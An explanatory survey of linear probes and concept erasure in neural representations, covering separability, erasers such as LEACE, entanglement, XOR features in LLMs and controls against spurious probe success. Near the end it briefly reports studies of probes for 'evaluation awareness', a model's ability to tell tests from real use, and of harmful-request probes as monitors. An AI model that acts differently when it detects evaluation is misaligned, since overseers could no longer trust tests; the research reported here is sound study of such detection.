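# Linear probes, concept erasure and the entanglement of concepts in learned representations

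## What do "linearly separable" and "entangled" mean?

Linear probing and concept erasure are two methods for studying what a neural network encodes about its inputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence or the identity of a speaker, from the numbers the network computes. Concept erasure edits those numbers until the property is no longer predictable from them. Researchers use both methods to test whether a network represents two properties separately or mixes them. A good part of the disagreement over the answers arises because "separable", "tangled", "entangled" and "disentangled" each have several meanings in the literature, some of them close to opposites.

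### Representations, concepts and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, from the previous layer's output. This vector is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and still a standard test bed, can reduce a whole paragraph to one vector of 768 numbers. Each paragraph is then a point in a 768-dimensional space.

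A *concept* is a labelled property of inputs. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define it as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. Most of what follows uses two of their examples, the gender and the profession of the person in a short biography. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 such biographies, covering 28 occupations, from a public archive of web pages. They took each person's occupation from the first sentence ("Nancy Lee is a registered nurse") and gender from the pronouns, and gave their classifiers only the text after that first sentence. They recorded gender with two values, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, later ran the biographies through BERT and kept one vector for each, so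 each biography is a point with a gender label and a profession label.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the parts of a probing experiment. There is an original model *f*, which somebody has already trained on a task of its own, and *f*ₗ(*x*) is its representation of input *x* at layer *l*. The probe *g* is a second classifier that maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a predicted label *z*. The researcher freezes *f*, computes representations for a set of labelled inputs, trains *g* on some of them and scores it on others. For a concept with two values, a *linear probe* computes

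w · h + b

where h is the representation and w and b are the numbers that training adjusts. A positive result means "woman", say, and a negative one "man". For 28 professions the probe computes 28 such scores and outputs the profession with the highest. The name goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who used these probes to compare the layers of a network.

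A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Professors account for 118,400 of the biographies, so a probe that always outputs "professor" is right about 30% of the time. Here, "chance" for profession means that figure, the accuracy of the best constant guess, rather than one in 28. Belinkov also points out that the score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as the network, which is easy to forget when a paper reports a single number per layer.

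### Separable and decodable

Two sets of points are *linearly separable* if some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. In symbols, there are a vector w and a number b such that w · h + b is positive for every h in the first set and negative for every h in the second. The sets are not linearly separable if every choice of w and b leaves even one point on the wrong side. A concept is *linearly decodable* if a linear probe predicts it better than chance on new data, which is a much weaker condition.

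A concept can be linearly decodable without being linearly separable. Suppose a network represents each person as a single number, with male surgeons at −3, female surgeons at −1, male nurses at 1 and female nurses at 3, and equally many people in each group. Profession is linearly separable because a cut at 0 divides surgeons from nurses without error. Gender is not linearly separable, because men and women alternate along the line and no single cut separates them. But a cut at −2 classifies gender correctly for three of the four groups. That is 75% accuracy where chance is 50%, so gender is still linearly decodable.

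Real data looks more like the gender half of this example. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies. They then drew a training sample with 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, and balanced the test sample in the same way, so that occupation did not predict gender. A linear classifier given only the list of words that remained in each biography still got gender right 65.5% of the time. Gender is clearly decodable from those word lists, but it would be odd to call it separable when the classifier got about a third of the new biographies wrong.

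Whether a concept is linearly separable depends on which points are considered. Even if the points in a finite sample are labeled at random, a hyperplane can almost certainly separate them as long as there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. For example, if someone labeled each of a thousand biographies by flipping a coin, they could very likely find a hyperplane in BERT's 768 dimensions that divides heads from tails. A claim that a network makes a concept linearly separable therefore has to cover the whole range of inputs, including those outside the training sample.

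Many authors use the term more loosely. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) defines linear separability as the maximum accuracy that a linear classifier can achieve, which turns a yes-or-no property into a percentage. Alain and Bengio likewise write of a "level" of linear separability that rises from layer to layer. This usage is clear when the accuracy is given with it, but more likely to mislead when it isn't. For example, *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* treats the finding that a linear decoder can "to an extent" recover object categories as evidence that those categories are "linearly separable, or partially untangled". From here on, this report uses "linearly separable" only in the strict sense and calls anything short of that "linearly decodable", giving the accuracy where it matters.

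### Erasers

An *eraser* is a function that edits a representation so that some concept can no longer be predicted from it. To erase gender from the biographies, an eraser replaces each biography's vector with another of the same length. Deleting "she" and "his" from the text had a similar aim, but De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting every word that correlates with gender would not be feasible. An eraser doesn't require finding those words, because it edits the vector instead of the text.

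Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for erasing a concept. The first is fairness, since a recruiter may want a classifier that cannot use gender. The second is interpretability, where a researcher removes a concept from a model's internal state and sees how the output changes.

Whether a concept is "no longer predictable" depends on which predictors are allowed. Belrose and colleagues use the term *guardedness* for the case where no predictor from a chosen family does better than a constant guess. *Linear guardedness* means that no linear predictor does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, a class of error measures that includes the usual ones for linear and logistic regression. Their eraser, LEACE, achieves this with the smallest possible affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift). The guarantee covers only linear predictors, so a nonlinear one may still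 recover the concept. He, Li and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and therefore also test their erasers against nonlinear attackers.

Replacing every vector with zeros would erase gender, but it would also erase profession. Judging an erasure therefore takes two measurements, which Naowarat and colleagues call *leakage* and *interference*. Leakage is how well a probe can still predict the erased concept, and interference is how much the erasure has damaged prediction of the other concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the BERT vectors, for instance, accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

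### Three things called entanglement

Somebody who calls gender and profession "entangled" might mean any of three things.

The labels may correlate in the data. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion of the biographies, so the word "surgeon" is already evidence about gender before any network has processed anything. He and colleagues call inference of this kind *imputation*, and they put a ceiling on it. Their measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn member of one class gets a higher score than a randomly drawn member of the other; 0.5 is chance. For two binary concepts, the best AUROC that anyone can reach on the second from the label of the first alone is

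½ + |β| / 2

where β is the difference between the two groups in how common the first label is. If surgeons were 2% of the women and 10% of the men (invented figures), β would be −0.08 and the ceiling 0.54. He and colleagues set imputation apart from what the representation adds among people who share the same first label. The balanced sample of biographies makes much the same cut. Occupation was useless as a clue there, so the 65.5% must come from other differences in how the texts describe men and women.

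The representation may also encode the two concepts in shared directions. We can define this geometric claim precisely in terms of erasers. Two concepts are entangled when no eraser of a stated kind can remove one without damaging the other. In the one-number example, the men average −1 and the women average 1. An affine eraser can only multiply by a constant and add another. Any nonzero multiplier leaves a gap between the two averages that a linear probe can exploit, and a multiplier of zero destroys profession along with gender, so for affine erasers the two concepts are as entangled as they could be. But a nonlinear eraser can send every negative number to −2 and every positive number to 2. This removes gender and preserves profession, because male and female surgeons now share one point and male and female nurses share the other. Whether two concepts are entangled therefore depends on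 which erasers are allowed, even when the representation stays the same. It can also depend on which concept is erased. Naowarat and colleagues note that even if removing concept A spares concept B, removing B may not spare A.

Finally, the two concepts may act together on the model's behaviour. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the biographies, swapped the remaining gendered words for their counterparts and ran their occupation classifiers again. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the simplest classifier, 4.6% with a recurrent neural network and 12.2% with one built on averaged word vectors. Wording that signals gender therefore influenced the predicted occupation somewhat. A probe cannot show this influence because the researcher trains it after the original model is finished. Belinkov describes a main limitation of probing as the fact that a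 successful probe does not show whether the model uses the property at all.

These can occur separately. A network can represent both concepts along one axis even when the dataset is perfectly balanced, as in the one-number example, where the four groups were of equal size. In the rest of the discussion, "entangled" has the geometric meaning, always relative to a kind of eraser. Correlation in the dataset is called *label correlation*, and joint effects on output are described as claims about behaviour.

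### A leak or an achievement?

Suppose a linear probe can predict both gender and profession from the same vectors. Whether that is good news depends on the field.

In work on fairness and privacy, decodability is usually undesirable. An example from He and colleagues is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The same vectors may reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, an invasive treatment that the recipients are not authorized to know about. Anyone with the vectors and chest-tube records for some of the patients can train a probe to predict whether the others had one. Decodability here measures how exposed the private information is, and "leakage" in this literature often means any such disclosure, whether or not an eraser has been applied.

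Neuroscientists who study vision tend to see the same result as a success. Much of their vocabulary comes from DiCarlo and Cox's *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007). The images that Joe's face could cast on the retina as its pose, size and position change form a curved surface in the space of retinal activity, and Sam's face has a surface of its own. DiCarlo and Cox call the two surfaces tangled when no hyperplane can separate them. The retina contains the information needed to tell the faces apart, but the surfaces are tangled there, like two sheets of paper crumpled together. They become less tangled further along the visual pathway. DiCarlo and Cox report that linear classifiers could identify an object's category, despite changes in position and size, from about 200 neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of that pathway. The same classifiers failed on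 a simulated population of equal size from the primary visual cortex. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* states that the field considers increasing linear separability to be the pathway's key computational goal.

In *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells*, Gáspár, Polack and colleagues (2019) simulated 500 neurons that respond to striped patterns and used a linear decoder to pick the stripes' orientation from ten options. When the stripes' position (their phase) was fixed, the decoder was right about 87% of the time from the neurons' membrane potentials. When the phase varied, accuracy dropped to chance (10%), although the potentials still contained orientation information that an optimal nonlinear decoder could use. Passing the potentials through a firing threshold made orientation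 linearly decodable again but lost some of the total information. They use "entangled" to describe the contorted boundary between orientations before the threshold.

In these examples, Joe and Sam are two values of *one* concept, identity, and variation in everything else tangles them together. Entanglement between two concepts, such as identity and pose, is a different relation. DiCarlo and Cox think a good representation should let a downstream reader recover a face's pose as well as its identity. They contrast this with the textbook ideal, in which each face collapses to a single point, which serves identity equally well but discards pose.

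Some definitions of disentanglement require a representation to encode different factors in directions roughly at right angles to each other. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) call a representation "abstract" if it meets this requirement and also encodes each factor linearly, so that a linear map can recover any factor whatever the values of the others. They call a representation "disentangled" if it meets the right-angle requirement, even if the encoding isn't linear. In their main experiments, they trained networks on inputs with two hidden factors, fitted a linear decoder on three quadrants of the factor space and tested it on the fourth. The decoder explained about 96% of the variance in the factors, which they took as evidence of an abstract representation. If the decoder had recovered only one of the two factors, that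 would have been evidence against it.

Other measures of disentanglement have even stricter requirements. According to Naowarat and colleagues, the measures common in machine learning assume that the true factors behind the data are known and that each factor ideally has its own dimension in the representation, and neither assumption holds for a concept like profession in natural text. They instead group research on concept subspaces by the question it addresses. In probing studies, researchers have asked whether a concept can be decoded, and in erasure studies, whether it is disentangled from other concepts.

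## If a linear probe can read a second concept, are the two concepts entangled?

A successful linear probe shows that some direction in the representation carries information about the second concept. It does not show whether the two concepts are entangled, because it does not test whether an eraser could remove the first and leave the second intact. For example, linear probes score 100% on both concepts in each of two very small representations, but erasing one concept leaves the other intact in the first representation and removes it in the second.

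### The square and the single axis

Let A and B be independent concepts, each with the value +1 or −1, and suppose a network stores them as

x = (A, B)

The four possible inputs are then the corners of a square. The sign of the first coordinate gives A, and the sign of the second gives B. Setting the first coordinate to zero erases A. This leaves (0, B), from which a probe can still predict B perfectly.

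Now suppose that A and B are things an input may contain, that no input contains both, and that the network stores a single number:

x = +1 if A is present, −1 if B is present, 0 if neither is

A cut at ½ separates the inputs with A from all others, and a cut at −½ does the same for B, so both probes are again always right. But because there is only one direction to remove, an affine eraser can remove A only by sending every input to the same point, which also removes B, as it did with the surgeons and nurses on a single line.

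A and B are independent in the square and mutually exclusive on the single axis, but this difference in labels doesn't cause the damage. Suppose the labels are still mutually exclusive and the three kinds of input equally common, but A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and neither at (0, 0). An eraser that keeps only the number x₁/2 + x₂ maps A to ½, B to 1 and neither to 0. Inputs without A now also average ½, so A is linearly guarded, but a threshold of ¾ still separates B perfectly. This example differs from the single axis only in its layout, since the labels and probe scores are the same.

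Small networks can learn single axes of this kind. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of synthetic features into fewer numbers and reconstruct the list. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. At first they did this with antipodal pairs, in which one feature's direction is the exact negative of the other's. The reconstruction step can separate the two because it replaces negative results with zero.

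Some researchers use probe success to measure disentanglement. *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (2026) examines a speech codec, a network that compresses recordings, whose vectors have one part for speech and another for room acoustics. Probes could read speaker identity almost only from the speech part, but they could read room information from both parts. This is good evidence that the speech part also contains room information. It doesn't show whether speaker and room are entangled within that part, where they could be laid out like the square or like the single axis.

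### When all four combinations occur

The single axis works only because A and B never occur together. If all four combinations occur and both concepts are linearly separable, their separating directions cannot be parallel. If they were, both probes would compute the same number, up to scale, and differ only in their thresholds. Two thresholds divide a line into at most three intervals, which is too few to separate four combinations. This is consistent with the earlier example, where all four groups of surgeons and nurses lie on one line, at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and gender is not linearly separable.

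So perfect probes on a dataset with all four combinations do rule out a single shared axis. They don't guarantee that B survives the erasure of A in full. Here is a representation in which it does not, with the four kinds of input equally common:

| Input | Representation | What remains after erasing A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (6, 4) | 4 |
| A only | (6, 0) | 0 |
| B only | (5, 1) | 1 |
| Neither | (0, 3) | 3 |

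Suppose four equally common kinds of input lie at (6, 4) with both A and B, (6, 0) with A only, (5, 1) with B only and (0, 3) with neither. The two labels are independent, and a linear probe can read each one perfectly: A is present when the first coordinate exceeds 5½, and B is present when half the first coordinate plus the second exceeds 3. Inputs with A average (6, 2) and those without it average (2½, 2), so an affine eraser has to discard the first coordinate to close the gap. The second coordinate is 4 or 1 for inputs with B and 0 or 3 for those without it, so the best single cut classifies three of the four kinds correctly. Erasing A therefore lowers accuracy on B from 100% to 75%. In general, how much survives erasure can be calculated from the averages and the spread of the data.

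### Three concepts at once

Results for pairs of concepts can also mislead about larger groups. Suppose the network stores the product of A and B alongside them:

x = (A, B, A×B)

The product is −1 exactly when A and B differ, so it encodes their *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them holds. No linear probe can separate XOR in the plain square, because the corners that share a value are diagonally opposite. The best linear probe isolates one corner and gets 75% accuracy. With the third coordinate, a linear probe can separate XOR as well as A and B.

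Every pair of these three concepts passes the erasure test, because setting any one coordinate to zero removes its concept and leaves the other two untouched. But A equals B times the product, so A can still be recovered exactly from the other two coordinates. A remains linearly guarded because multiplying two coordinates is not a linear operation. An eraser that must also guard A against nonlinear predictors can preserve either B or the product, but not both.

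### Do language models represent XORs?

Rohin Shah suggested in a comment thread about a Google DeepMind paper that language models which linearly represent two features often represent their XOR as well, even when it has no obvious use. Marks (2024) set out to prove Shah wrong but ended up agreeing with him in the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*

Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks took the model's 5,120-number vector at the final full stop and trained linear probes on 80% of the statements. Marks trained one probe to predict the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*", a property with no evident use. In every case Marks checked, the XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect on the remaining statements.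 The result held after Marks split the statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average vector from its members, so that no linear probe could tell the two groups apart.

One commenter got a weaker result on a different model when probing for the XOR of the Alice/Bob prefix and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes scored above 90% on each property alone but at most 75% on the XOR. Another commenter pointed out that a probe can reach about 75% by computing "A or B", so this is the result one would expect from a model with no XOR direction.

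The strongest version of the claim is that a model represents all XORs of its features, including XORs of XORs. This cannot be true for more than a couple of dozen features, as a commenter showed using a matrix theorem by Forster. If every combination of *n* binary features can occur, separating all their XORs takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 25 features that is about 5,800, more than LLaMA-2-13B has.

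Marks doubted that even the simpler XORs appear by chance in any large vector, and tested this by shuffling the model's weights and probing again. One reply objected that a shuffled network is a poor comparison because it lacks the general-purpose representations that training produces. Another proposed that the XORs arise because models compute A slightly differently depending on whether B is present. In thousands of dimensions, a probe can detect the XOR from a small but systematic difference.

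*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives a concrete case of XOR as a by-product. Newgas trained a small network to report, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both were active. The hidden units fell into four classes according to how they responded to any one pair. A weighted sum of the four classes can reproduce any function of the two inputs, including XOR, which was not part of the task. This seems to me the most natural explanation of why probes can read XOR in LLaMA, though a toy network differs considerably from LLaMA.

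### Testing a probe across values of the other concept

Marks worried more about how XORs affect probes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for A using only inputs where B is −1. On those inputs the product A×B equals −A, so it predicts A as well as A's own coordinate does, and the probe will use both. When B is +1, the product equals A instead, so the weight the probe learned for it has the wrong sign.

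Suppose the network stores (kA, B, A×B), where *k* is the size of A's coordinate relative to the product's. A probe trained where B is −1 learns the weights (k, 0, −1), and its score on the training inputs is (k² + 1)A. Where B is +1, its score is (k² − 1)A. If *k* is 1, this score is zero, and the probe does no better than chance. If *k* is 2, the score shrinks from 5A to 3A but still has the right sign. Shah replied to Marks with a similar argument that basic features are probably more prominent than XORs, so probes mostly transfer. Newgas's network is consistent with this, because reading XOR from it takes much larger weights than reading a single input, and the usual training penalties discourage large weights.

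A probe can give evidence about how two concepts are laid out if it is trained for A where B has one value and tested where B has the other. Neuroscientists call the resulting accuracy *cross-condition generalization performance*. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) applies this measure to recordings from two monkeys that had learned to repeat or switch their previous choice according to a visual cue. While the cue was on the screen, a linear decoder could read the rule (repeat or switch) from the first monkey's neurons, but its accuracy across conditions was at chance. In the second monkey, which performed the task equally well, the rule was the variable that generalized best across conditions.

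Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, relate transfer to geometry. Suppose the concepts are shape and colour. Draw one arrow from the average red circle to the average red square, and another between the blue averages. Let α be the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. For a shape probe trained on red items, the error on blue items is approximately

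Φ(−αd / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the length of the blue arrow divided by the spread of blue items along the probe's direction. With *d* at 4, the error is about 2% when α is 1, 12% when α is 0.6 and 50% when α is 0. Under their symmetry assumptions, only an XOR component can lower α. In the example above, α is (k² − 1)/(k² + 1), so *k* = 2 gives 0.6.

The formula applies once the researcher centres the blue items on their own midpoint. If a probe still fails after this step, and A is clearly decodable in both groups, the direction for A probably changes with B. Without the step, a probe can also fail because the midpoint has moved while the direction has stayed the same. Neither failure shows by itself that erasing A would damage B. For example, the representation (A, B, A×B) fails the test completely, yet a linear eraser can remove A from it and leave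 B intact. Accuracy well below chance means the direction has reversed. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a classifier trained to tell whether a player was on the left or right in a game scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the player was chasing, and 0.32 on the position of the prey the player had not chosen.

The interpretation of a successful transfer also depends on whether the test points are shifted first. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) compares a decoder applied unchanged with one that first shifts the test points so that their centre matches that of the training points. The shift removes errors caused by a displaced midpoint, but it can also hide a shared axis. For example, suppose male and female surgeons lie at −3 and −1 on one axis, and male and female nurses at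 1 and 3. A gender probe trained on surgeons cuts at −2 and calls every nurse a woman. Shifting the nurses by −4 makes the probe right every time, although no affine eraser can remove gender without destroying profession. Perfect transfer *without* a shift, for both concepts, is stronger evidence against a shared axis. One cut then works for A on all inputs and another for B, so the two directions cannot be parallel.

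The test also detects the problem in the table above. A probe for B trained only on the two inputs with A sets its threshold at 2 on the second coordinate and misclassifies both inputs without A. Probes trained on all four inputs did not reveal the problem.

In language models the results are mixed. Marks found that a truth probe trained on the "Alice:" statements worked well on the "Bob:" statements, but that probes transferred less reliably from unnegated to negated statements. Zeng and Wang (2026) applied the test to Llama and Qwen models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, using a task whose hidden rule reversed without warning. They reported ordinary decoding accuracy separately, because a variable can be decodable from a high-dimensional representation even when the decoder doesn't transfer. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task improved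 transfer by about 13%.

### The best case for the inference

A successful probe for a second concept, B, makes entanglement with the first concept, A, more plausible when the network's task does not require B, the labels of A and B correlate, and the representation is small. Training then puts little pressure on the network to represent B in a separate direction, so the simplest explanation for the probe's success is that B shares A's direction.

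Elhage and colleagues observed something close to this. When two features were correlated and a network had room for only one, it stored their sum, scaled by 1/√2, and dropped their difference. The networks did this only as a last resort. Given enough room, they represented correlated features at right angles, which is the best layout for concept erasure. The argument therefore needs evidence that space is short, beyond the fact that a vector has hundreds of dimensions.

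The premise that the task does not need B is also weak support for entanglement, since networks may keep information simply because nothing in training removes it. *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* explains the room information in the codec's speech part this way. Training pushed speaker information out of the acoustic part, but did not similarly push room information out of the speech part. Probes can also succeed for several other reasons unrelated to shared directions.

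Correlated labels are the biggest problem when inferring entanglement from probe accuracy. Suppose A and B are each +1 half the time and agree on 90% of inputs. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear probes for three noiseless representations.

| What the network stores | All inputs: A, B | Inputs where A and B differ: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100%, 90% | 100%, 0% |
| The sum A + B | 95%, 95% | 50%, 50% |
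| Both, as (A, B) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

A probe reads B with at least 90% accuracy in every row, including the one where the network stores nothing about B beyond what A implies. Accuracy on the rare inputs where the labels differ distinguishes the three cases far better than overall accuracy does. But in real data, noise in two separate directions could also produce low accuracy on those inputs. To establish entanglement, a researcher would still have to erase A and show that the probe's accuracy on B falls by more than the label correlation would explain.

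## What else can make a linear probe succeed?

A linear probe can score well because its input has many dimensions, because it memorises words, because the network carries information its task doesn't require, or because some other property correlates with the concept. Each explanation has its own control, and passing one control doesn't rule out the other explanations.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

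Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on them has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per dimension plus the constant b. Suppose someone labels 4,097 inputs by flipping a coin and requires the probe to output exactly +1 for heads and −1 for tails. This gives 4,097 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, which have a solution for any sequence of flips if no single hyperplane contains all the points. The probe then gets 100% accuracy on these inputs even though their labels are random.

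Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem applies to larger samples. It counts the two-way labellings of N points in d dimensions that a hyperplane can separate. If the points are in general position (no hyperplane contains more than d of them), the share of labellings that are separable equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When d is 4,096, the share is 100% up to 4,097 points, about 98.5% at 8,000, exactly half at 8,194 and about 1% at 8,400. Real representations often lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, which makes arbitrary labels harder to fit, but a probe may still be able to fit them on a dataset of a few thousand inputs.

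This is why researchers score probes on held-out data. The coin flips for the training inputs don't help predict the flips for new ones, so the perfect probe drops to 50% on new inputs. The gap can be large in practice. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that, of the nonlinear probes that had learned something from their training set, 72% had the right answer in their top ten predictions for less than a tenth of new inputs.

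Some researchers also shuffle the labels and train the probe again. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this with 13 language models. Its probes predicted which of three states the evidence supplied with a question was in. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled ones. This is a weak control because almost any probe trained on shuffled labels would fall to chance on new inputs. It mainly catches mistakes such as scoring a probe on its own training data.

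A more informative check, described in *What are They Thinking?* (2026), is to shrink the representation with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. A probe on ten such directions can fit arbitrary labels for only 11 points in general position. If it does nearly as well as a probe on the full representation, the number of dimensions does not explain the score. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the concept may lie in a low-variance direction that the reduction removed.

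### Memorising words

Testing a probe on held-out sentences is a weaker check against memorization when those sentences contain the same words as the training sentences. A probe for parts of speech can learn that vectors for "dog" get the label "noun" and apply this to "dog" in a new sentence. The representation then only has to identify the word, because the probe has learned the word's part of speech from the training labels.

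Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe can be by memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech, the same in every sentence. No network can have learned these tags in advance, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called this a *control task*, and defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

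| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. The linear probe also memorised, reaching 71% accuracy on the random tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

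Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity may be easier to read there. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* notes that these results do not settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

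Later work has repeated the test on newer models. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), nonlinear probes on BERT and a pruned Llama model did much better on real labels than on random ones in all five tasks. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) ran control tasks for 12 concepts on two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and used selectivity instead of the raw score to measure how decodable each concept was. But selectivity is a poor measure of how much information a representation contains, because it can be negative even when a probe does well. When Hewitt and Liang trained a probe with one hidden layer to find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on, it scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task.

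A probe can also memorise things other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states from a model's written-out reasoning, labelled as "recovering" or "failed". Success rates differed by position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by identifying a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, so position alone does not explain their scores.

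Another option is to keep the test words out of the probe's training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for character counts, argues that this split makes control tasks unnecessary. The split does prevent a probe from succeeding by memorising individual words, but the probe could still use cues that carry over to new words, such as their length.

### Information the network did not need

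A probe that has memorised nothing may still detect information that the network's training task did not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose an answer.

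They trained one set of networks on these 69,652 pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. To prevent memorisation, they used different verbs in the probe's training and test sentences. For the simplest network, a bag-of-words model that adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, the probe scored 82.2% when the network was trained on past-tense pairs and 82.4% when it was trained on ordinary pairs (chance was 50%). They repeated the comparison for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. Across four networks and three properties, restricting the training data never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

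The probes in this experiment had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they were not linear. The rules for sorting sentences by tense matched the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so the "past-tense" data probably contained some present-tense sentences.

Much of the tense information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on a large body of text before the inference training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% for the bag-of-words model. With random vectors, accuracy still did not depend on whether tense was useful. It was 61.4% after past-tense training and 61.3% after ordinary training.

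They also trained networks on an artificial task, classifying whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in a random half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. As they reduced the network's hidden size from 600 units to 10, the probe's accuracy fell while performance on the main task stayed about the same. Larger networks apparently keep irrelevant information that smaller ones would drop.

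*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that small transformers also encode variables they do not need, and there is similar evidence from larger speech models. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes could read speech sounds from the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, and speaker identity from the top layers of a model tuned to transcribe speech. The study also reconstructed the representations from the labels. Speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction of the speaker model's top layers, and speaker identity contributed very little to that of the transcription model's. A probe needs only a small, consistent difference between classes, so it can succeed on a concept that accounts for a negligible share of the representation's variance.

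To find out what training contributed, researchers can run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this with 100 random copies of BERT. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard brain-imaging analysis appeared to detect responses to human emotion in a dead fish.) The test gives a p-value of

(1 + k) / (100 + 1)

where k is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

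A random network still passes on information about which words it received, and the probe itself can learn which words go with a good review. The effect persists in newer models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the raw dimensions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B for interpretable features. Its scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. When a probe fails the random-weights test, its score is no evidence that training put the concept in the network, though the trained network may still have it.

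### Reading a correlated property

A probe may also succeed by using a *proxy*, a property that correlates with the named concept in the data. Probes tend to use proxies even when they don't need them. The gender and profession labels in the biographies are a simple example, but proxies are often unlabeled.

Probes for "evaluation awareness", a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, can succeed by detecting the format of the prompt. Researchers have trained these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote prompts for Llama 3.1 8B to separate format from context, and found that the probes responded mainly to format. The model may still represent being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that training on paired examples that break the link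 between format and context recovers a genuine signal.

A natural control is to train a classifier on the text alone and check whether the probe beats it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for harmful requests scored above 98% on data like their training data, but simple classifiers based on word counts nearly matched them. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires this comparison for probes that test whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, using the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences in the text.

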